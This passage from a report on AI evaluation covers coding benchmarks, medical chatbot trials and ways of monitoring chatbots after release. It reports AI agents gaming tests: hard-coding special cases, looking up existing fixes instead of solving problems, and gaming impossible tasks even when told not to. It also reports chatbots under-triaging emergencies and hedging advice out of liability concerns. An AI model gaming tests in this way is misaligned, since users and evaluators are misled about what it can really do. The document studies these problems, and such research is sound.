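| £65 | No | £0 | £4 | £0 |
| £50 | No | £0 | £4 | £4 |

Both faulty versions receive the same reward as correct code, so training does not discourage either. A third test at £50 would catch both. But an agent that could see the new test could add another special case, so it helps to hide the tests.

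Security flaws are harder to catch because functional tests mostly use the inputs that ordinary users would send. A search box can find the right customer for every tested name and still reveal the whole customer list to someone who types a malicious command. Human reviewers miss such flaws too. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a coding benchmark, mentions that an AI agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in a project's own version of a change. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported it to the project's maintainers.

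### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem pairs a reported issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change people wrote to resolve it. The agent sees the report and the old code, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500, known as SWE-bench Verified.

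Maintainers of open-source projects decide which proposed changes to merge into the code. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written changes as they would in real life. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, and they were not told who or what had written each change.

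The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as full marks. If the maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34 per cent of problems, the model would score 34/68, or 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded them than when the tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

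The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting changes: some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the reported problem. Poor style might matter little to somebody who only wants the bug fixed. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any change that the maintainers rated as more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 per cent of the human changes met it, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

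METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI changes. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the share rejected may be quite different today. METR also found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

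### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also be too strict. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

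They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. The other flawed problems had miscellaneous faults.

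About 82 of the full 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, barely above the record at the time.

But models did pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning when the project had introduced it. The projects are public, so their code and release notes end up in training data. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark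 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

METR's study seems to suggest the opposite. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a change worth merging. But OpenAI's engineers considered whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers considered whether a particular failed change was good enough to merge. The two findings can both be true, because a change that fails an unfair test may also be bad.

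OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. Most of the faults were familiar, but human reviewers judged that 9.4 per cent of the tasks mainly had the opposite problem, tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate had nevertheless risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Weak tests may account for some of the passes on broken tasks. Models may have passed others because they had memorised the answer or found it somewhere.

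### How often models game the tests

For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's team at Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, built an AI agent to check the records of test runs for cases where a model had looked up the answer. In 63 per cent of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. The model's score dropped sharply when the team blocked the project's history and restricted internet access.

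A user might not mind an agent using an existing fix, since a programmer who finds one should normally use it too. But buyers read the score as a forecast of how the agent will do on bugs nobody has fixed, and the score is weak evidence of that. Code like the £80 special case is worse, because it harms the user directly.

Gui tested models on new problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to get hold of the answer, mostly on the hardest problems, though the models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments where the answer was available.

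An example with invented figures shows why that is plausible. Suppose that in such an environment an honest attempt passes 90 per cent of the time on easy problems and 5 per cent on hard ones, while searching for the answer works 40 per cent of the time on both. Training would then favour honest work on easy problems and searching on hard ones. Tests that require a function name the agent can't work out make this worse, because the agent can then pass only by luck or by knowing the answer. However, any resourceful agent might start looking around when it gets stuck, so the pattern alone doesn't prove where the habit came from.

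Anthropic has measured gaming on coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. What a user needs there is to be told that the task can't be done, much as they need a chatbot to admit that it doesn't know. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of the company's system cards, gives the share of attempts in which the model gamed the test:

| Model | No special instruction | Told not to game the test |
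|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The instruction reduced gaming, but the newer model still gamed one attempt in five. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 gamed more often with such an instruction (31.6 per cent) than without it (24.0 per cent). These problems are designed to elicit gaming, so the rates in everyday work are probably much lower. Both models have since had several successors.

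Benchmark organisers have begun to check how an agent passed as well as whether it passed. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands, now requires a full record of every passing run and gives zero to runs that exploited a loophole. Companies can also repair or remove training environments that reward gaming the tests. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to do this, but reports that the problem becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

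### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark is meant to measure what METR's maintainers were judging. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the agent has to infer some of what the maintainer wants.

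Ordinary tests are only part of the grading. If the agent wrote its own tests, a program runs them on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on the broken code doesn't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. A language model reviews qualities such as readability. Another model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, which addresses errors like the `get_annotation` one.

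One task was to move all of a program's warnings into a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the solution would have passed a test of the output. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a long warning would go there. FrontierCode fails the solution for this. That strictness benefits the programmers who will maintain the code, though somebody who only runs the program today would notice no difference.

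The second version, from October 2026, has larger tasks, and more of them involve security. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a task's description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both.

When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 per cent. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of mergeable changes, as the benchmark defines them, is at least as high as the score and usually higher. This is because a change that fails any "blocker" requirement scores zero, while one that meets them all gets a weighted share of the points for everything on the list of requirements, including matters of style. For example, a model that cleared the blockers on 60 per cent of tasks and earned 80 per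 cent of the points on those would score 48 per cent.

### Comparing paid work with a professional's

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored around 21 per cent in Anthropic's comparison.

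This standard is closer to a client's need than any unit test, because it applies to a finished piece of work. It is also demanding. A client with a small budget might be glad of work that is slightly worse than a professional's and far cheaper, but the index gives no credit for it. The index also penalises useless or harmful work no more than a near miss, so the 58.7 per cent of projects on which Fable 5.2 fell short could include both.

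### Can these graders be gamed too?

Any grader that developers optimise against is subject to Goodhart's law, but some are harder to exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that agents pose a particular problem because they can run code and often use the internet, which gives them many ways to reach a score.

To find weak points in FrontierCode's grading in advance, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then tightens the grading. The author also writes a good solution that differs from the expected one, to check that it passes. Lu and colleagues report 81 per cent fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than in SWE-Bench Pro. They keep the tasks private so that models don't learn them in training. The underlying projects are public, however, so a model with internet access could look up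 a project's own fix. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that runs flagged for unfair use of the internet get zero. Looking up the fix should also be less useful in the second version, because the benchmark's reference solution differs from the project's in 80 per cent of tasks.

The language model that judges readability is probably the least reliable part. It can make consistent errors, and an agent trained on its verdicts would learn to write code that it rates highly even where it is wrong, as chatbots learned to give answers that their human raters liked. A list of requirements also reflects one maintainer's preferences at one time. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously merged, so another maintainer might write a different list.

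Cognition also has a commercial interest, since it trains coding models and advertises their FrontierCode results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0 per cent on version 1.1 and 23.9 per cent on version 2.0, dropping from third to sixth among the eight models compared. Tuning to the old benchmark probably doesn't explain the drop, because Cognition built SWE-2 by further training another company's model, Kimi K3, whose score fell just as far. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the gains from the extra training seem to have carried over to new tasks.

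Judging whole freelance projects is slower and more expensive than running tests, which makes it awkward to use as a reward for millions of training attempts and offers some protection against agents learning to game it. But a company could train a model to predict the evaluators' verdicts and use its predictions as the reward, and agents might then learn to produce work that impresses at first sight. An evaluator looking at a finished website can see whether the pages load and the design is attractive, but a security hole or a wrong delivery charge on £50 orders may go unnoticed until the client's customers start using the site.

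## Medical chatbots tested on exam questions and used by the public

Developers often test medical chatbots on licensing exam questions, and language models now score well enough to pass. These scores are weak evidence of how conversations with the public go, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and requires one answer. Somebody at home with a bad headache doesn't know which facts matter, and has to decide whether to rest, see a doctor or call an ambulance. About 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

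### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what care they need. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so readers had to work out which details mattered.

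Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, respectively. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as a success. Each group produced 600 responses.

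The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for relevant conditions that the models had mentioned.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right course of action | With a person: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

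People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If 33 per cent of chatbot users succeeded, for example, about 46 per cent of the control group did. The chatbots made no significant difference to the course of action people chose, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

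On their own, the models identified conditions correctly in 94.9 per cent of cases but chose the right course of action in just 56.3 per cent. Poor communication therefore explains only part of the result for the course of action, but much more of the result for conditions.

The participants were paid volunteers imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might try harder or think less clearly. The models are also old, and ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would do better too.

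### Where the conversations failed

The models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69 per cent of the time when a person described it to them. People then left more than half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers.

On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of them were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 per cent of those were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a shorter list is less likely to include a correct condition. But a patient can't act on every possibility, and needs help to tell which one matters.

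The researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out some of the information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest. One person held back details to test the chatbot's suggestions against them.

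The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another focused its reply on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the illness. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number. The most dangerous error concerned a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain. Two people described the symptoms in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

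Users had little to help them spot such errors. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", although models can sound just as confident when they guess. Others noticed mistakes and steered the conversation back.

These failures need different fixes. A chatbot can get a detail the user left out by asking for it, as a doctor would ask how suddenly a headache began. It also has to make clear which possibility is most urgent and what to do about it, so that people don't overlook a correct suggestion.

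### Exam scores and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions would have predicted their results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, drawn from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores were higher than their users' success rates in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded.

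A more realistic test replaces the patient with another language model. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots, in 300 conversations in total. These simulated patients did considerably better than real people, choosing the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time.

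The test with simulated patients was consistently too optimistic, and it only weakly showed which scenarios would give real people trouble. Where simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, real people did about 3 points better on average. For Command R+ the figure was 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

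Newer simulations are designed to imitate how patients communicate. *VeriSim* (2026) gives its simulated patients communication problems, and human raters scored the patients' realism at 4.05 out of 5. But a conversation can look realistic without predicting how real people would fare. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, notes that it is unclear what raters should compare such conversations with. Transcripts of talking therapy are a poor guide, because people tend to be much more direct with chatbots. Bean and colleagues' comparison is a stronger check, but it requires a trial with real people first.

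### Does ChatGPT Health recognise an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how it triages patients, or sorts them by urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 cases, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with findings such as blood test results. The researchers ran each of the 60 texts in 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, added obstacles such as limited insurance, or added a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

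For half of the texts, the doctors who set the answers considered only one level correct.

| Correct level | Texts | Responses that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

The most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health "under-triaged" 51.6 per cent of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. All 33 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

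Those 64 responses came from four texts about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health underrated an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In one asthma response, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In an additional test, it recognised stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery in all 128 responses. Including these lowers the share of responses that underrated an emergency from 52 to 17 per cent. The rate depends heavily on which illnesses are tested, though missing most severe asthma attacks would be serious at either rate.

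In the same tests, the banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline appeared for only 4 of 14 texts about suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variations of the text, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger.

OpenAI disputed the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that people normally answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers asked for one recommendation from one message. OpenAI also said that it was still improving the product before a wider release and that only a limited number of people had access, although Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the product had already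 reached millions.

The journal's reviewers had raised similar concerns, according to the published *Peer Review File*. One thought the messages didn't read like a real patient's, and noted that the variations mostly made little difference to the answers, so 960 responses did not amount to 960 separate tests. Another expected people in a real emergency to call an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot. The researchers replied that some people will ask a chatbot anyway, and that real messages are often less complete than theirs, so performance was unlikely to be better in practice. Bean and colleagues' transcripts support the point about incomplete messages, but the study could not show how much follow-up questions would help.

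### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the 60 texts, without the variations, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They also rewrote the cases in a patient's words and varied whether the model answered freely or picked a letter for one of the four levels.

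| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 texts | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This only partly supports OpenAI. The format clearly matters, but letting the models answer freely made the emergency results look worse. In their free answers, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up in this illness) straight away, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The two language models that graded the answers usually counted this advice as "within 24–48 hours", because they were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached.

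Whether such advice is safe depends on what the patient does next. A doctor who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, and did not agree that the patient in the asthma case had to go to the emergency department. But advice with conditions is harder for a worried person to follow than "go now", and the Oxford participants often failed to act on correct suggestions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include scripted patient replies, so that a model can get answers to its questions before anyone grades its advice.

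Tests of other models found lower error rates, although they used different cases, which makes comparison difficult. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 per cent of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 22 per cent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written cases and found 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23, so their confidence ratings could not have helped a user catch the errors.

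### Grading conversations with doctors' scoring guides

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses 5,000 health conversations instead of exam questions. For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria for what a good reply should and should not contain. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and may cover, for example, accuracy or whether the reply sends the person to a doctor when necessary.

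This is much closer to what patients need than a multiple-choice exam, because a reply can earn credit for asking a question or explaining a risk clearly. However, a reply can still score well despite a serious omission. Suppose, using invented figures, that the scoring guide for a sudden, severe headache gives 10 points for recommending emergency care, 6 for asking how quickly the pain began, 5 for explaining possible causes and 4 for plain language. A reply that does everything except recommend emergency care gets 15 of the 25 points, or 60 per cent. A reply that only tells the person, in plain language, to call an ambulance gets 14, or 56 per cent.

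Doctors can prevent this by giving the vital item more weight, but *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench does not clearly explain its weights or formally link its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence.

Most HealthBench conversations were written largely by language models, so they may share the weaknesses of simulated patients. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, covering 26 specialties and 50 countries. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the benchmark's scores are adjusted for length because reply length can influence automated grading. These conversations are more realistic, but clinicians know which symptoms to mention, so the test reveals little about laypeople.

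Both versions grade a reply without checking what the reader does with it. In the Oxford trial, a grader looking for a relevant condition would have given the chatbots credit in about two thirds of conversations, but only about half as many users named one. *MDIA* also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models publishes the benchmark. It recommends treating the scores as technical evidence, not as a substitute for trials with patients.

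### Trials of AI help for patients and doctors

Doctors, too, can fail to make good use of AI help. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors did with its help. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they tested older systems.

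Chatbots may do more good when they have a narrower job, such as preparing a patient for an appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in Google's health app. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but one had detailed instructions to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect, suggest questions for the doctor and write a summary, while the other had minimal instructions. The analysis covered 802 adults preparing for a visit.

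| Result | Minimal instructions | Structured preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patients confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Preparation that clinicians rated comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |

The instructions address a weakness that appeared in the Oxford transcripts, since the chatbot no longer relies on patients to know what to mention. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial does not show whether either chatbot was better than none. The researchers, who all worked at Google, measured how prepared patients felt, not whether their health improved.

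Patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. The test was for at least a moderate correlation, so a weak one is possible. Still, a company that collects only satisfaction scores would learn little about its chatbot's medical quality.

In another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists rated the coordination of care much higher, and patients found communication easier. Research by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Xi (2026) in 2 Minute Medicine, found that an AI symptom checker made patients less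 uncertain and helped them choose a more suitable kind of care.

Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that advised patients directly instead of reporting to the doctor. Their month-long experiment at a large Chinese hospital covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. They randomly chose which of each doctor's patients could use the chatbot before an appointment, and 17 per cent of those with access used it. Access reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. Patients with access were also less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

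The changes matched the advice of the chatbot, which attached warnings to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer might be blamed for recommending a harmful drug, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time included protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. However, the experiment did not test this explanation by varying the developer's incentives, and caution about antibiotics is often medically justified.

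Doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients were probably better off without them. Total spending did not change, and patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, although that result was only marginally significant. To know whether the advice helped, researchers would have to find out which patients had needed the prescriptions they didn't get, and which of the extra tests found anything.

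## Feedback and monitoring after release

Chatbot companies seldom follow up on their users in that way. They mostly have conversation records and ratings from the few people who press a button. Hospitals can test a tool on their own patients before switching it on, as some did with the sepsis alarm, but the public's conversations with a chatbot are too varied to test fully in advance. Some laws require developers to monitor their products after release, but they still need methods that can find harm.

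### How 96 per cent approval can hide harm

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot for advice. The advice helps 900 of them and harms 100, and few of them rate it.

| Group | People | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 900 | 45 | 0 | 855 |
| Harmed | 100 | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 55 | 2 | 943 |

The approval rate is 55 out of 57, or 96 per cent, although the advice harmed 10 per cent of users.

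The 943 silent users are only part of the problem. In this example, harmed people are more likely than helped people to leave a rating (12 per cent against 5). If the company knew this and weighted each group by its true size, approval would rise to 98 per cent, because 10 of the 12 harmed people who left a rating liked the advice. They may not have found out yet that the advice was bad, and some never will.

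Approval also barely changes when harm increases. If the next version harmed twice as many people, 200, and everyone rated it as before, it would get 60 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down. Its approval would be 94 per cent, a drop of less than three points.

### Asking again after people have used the advice

Users may change their minds about an answer once they have relied on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to record such changes:

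1. The extension looked for conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics that often lead to a decision or action, such as shopping, travel and homework.
2. Right after the conversation, it asked the person to rate the answer on several five-point scales.
3. It then checked the emails the person opened in Gmail. An email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, such as a hotel booking, triggered a second request.
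4. The person saw the old conversation again, re-rated it, and could choose to share their browsing history from the time in between.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Scale | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
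| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People mostly rated the answers lower the second time. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and that evidence is weak because, with five independent scales, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. The 29 falls in clarity look more striking, but the test probably compared people instead of conversations, and there were only eight people.

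The interviews help explain the changes. One participant, relying on an answer from ChatGPT, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and one of them pointed out that it had been repealed. Another participant raised an answer's scores after reading several papers on the subject.

A matching email does not prove somebody acted on the advice. Homework made up 69 per cent of the recorded conversations, and the extension missed anything people did on their phones. The participants were all regular chatbot users, and most were students. The repeated questions made one participant warier of the chatbot's flattery, so the study may have caused some of the decline it measured. Nobody checked whether the participants' decisions turned out well.

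Developers have good reason to ask users for feedback some time after a conversation, because an immediate rating can't show whether they followed the AI's advice or whether it helped them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that following such advice did not improve their well-being.

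In the invented example, the company could survey 200 people chosen at random a month later. If everyone replied, about 20 replies, or 10 per cent, would come from people the advice had harmed. If half of those people had realised it by then, the company would estimate the harm at 5 per cent, which is too low but much more accurate than two thumbs-down in a thousand. Surveying only the 57 people who had left ratings would be a mistake because harmed people are overrepresented among them, at 12 of the 57, or 21 per cent.

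### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

Conversation records include the silent users, but they are often too private for staff to read, and far too numerous. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to get round both problems. Clio has language models do the reading and shows analysts only summaries of large groups:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
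2. The system groups conversations with similar answers and discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
3. A second model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A third model checks the summaries and removes any that still reveal something private.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also uncovered a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own. (For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic switches off some of the privacy protections so that authorised staff can trace the accounts.)

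Clio is poor at finding rare behaviour because it reports only patterns that many conversations share. It also can't capture what people do after they close the chat.

### Conversations that may weaken users' own judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, let Claude make their moral judgements, or let it make personal decisions that didn't fit their values. A typical example of the last risk is a user who sends a partner a message that Claude wrote.

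Claude Opus 4.5 rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating means a conversation could easily have this effect, not that it did. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that the effect had occurred, such as a user who wrote that they regretted sending the message.

| Risk | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
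| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Moral judgements left to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions at odds with the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, which is why one of its rates is higher than the rate for severe potential. The column's rates are probably too low, since few people go back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

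These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. The risks were concentrated in personal topics. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with under 1 per cent for software development.

The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". How much of this is harm is also debatable. Anthropic notes in its summary that users actively asked for these answers and usually accepted them. Someone who struggles to write a difficult message may be better off with a draft.

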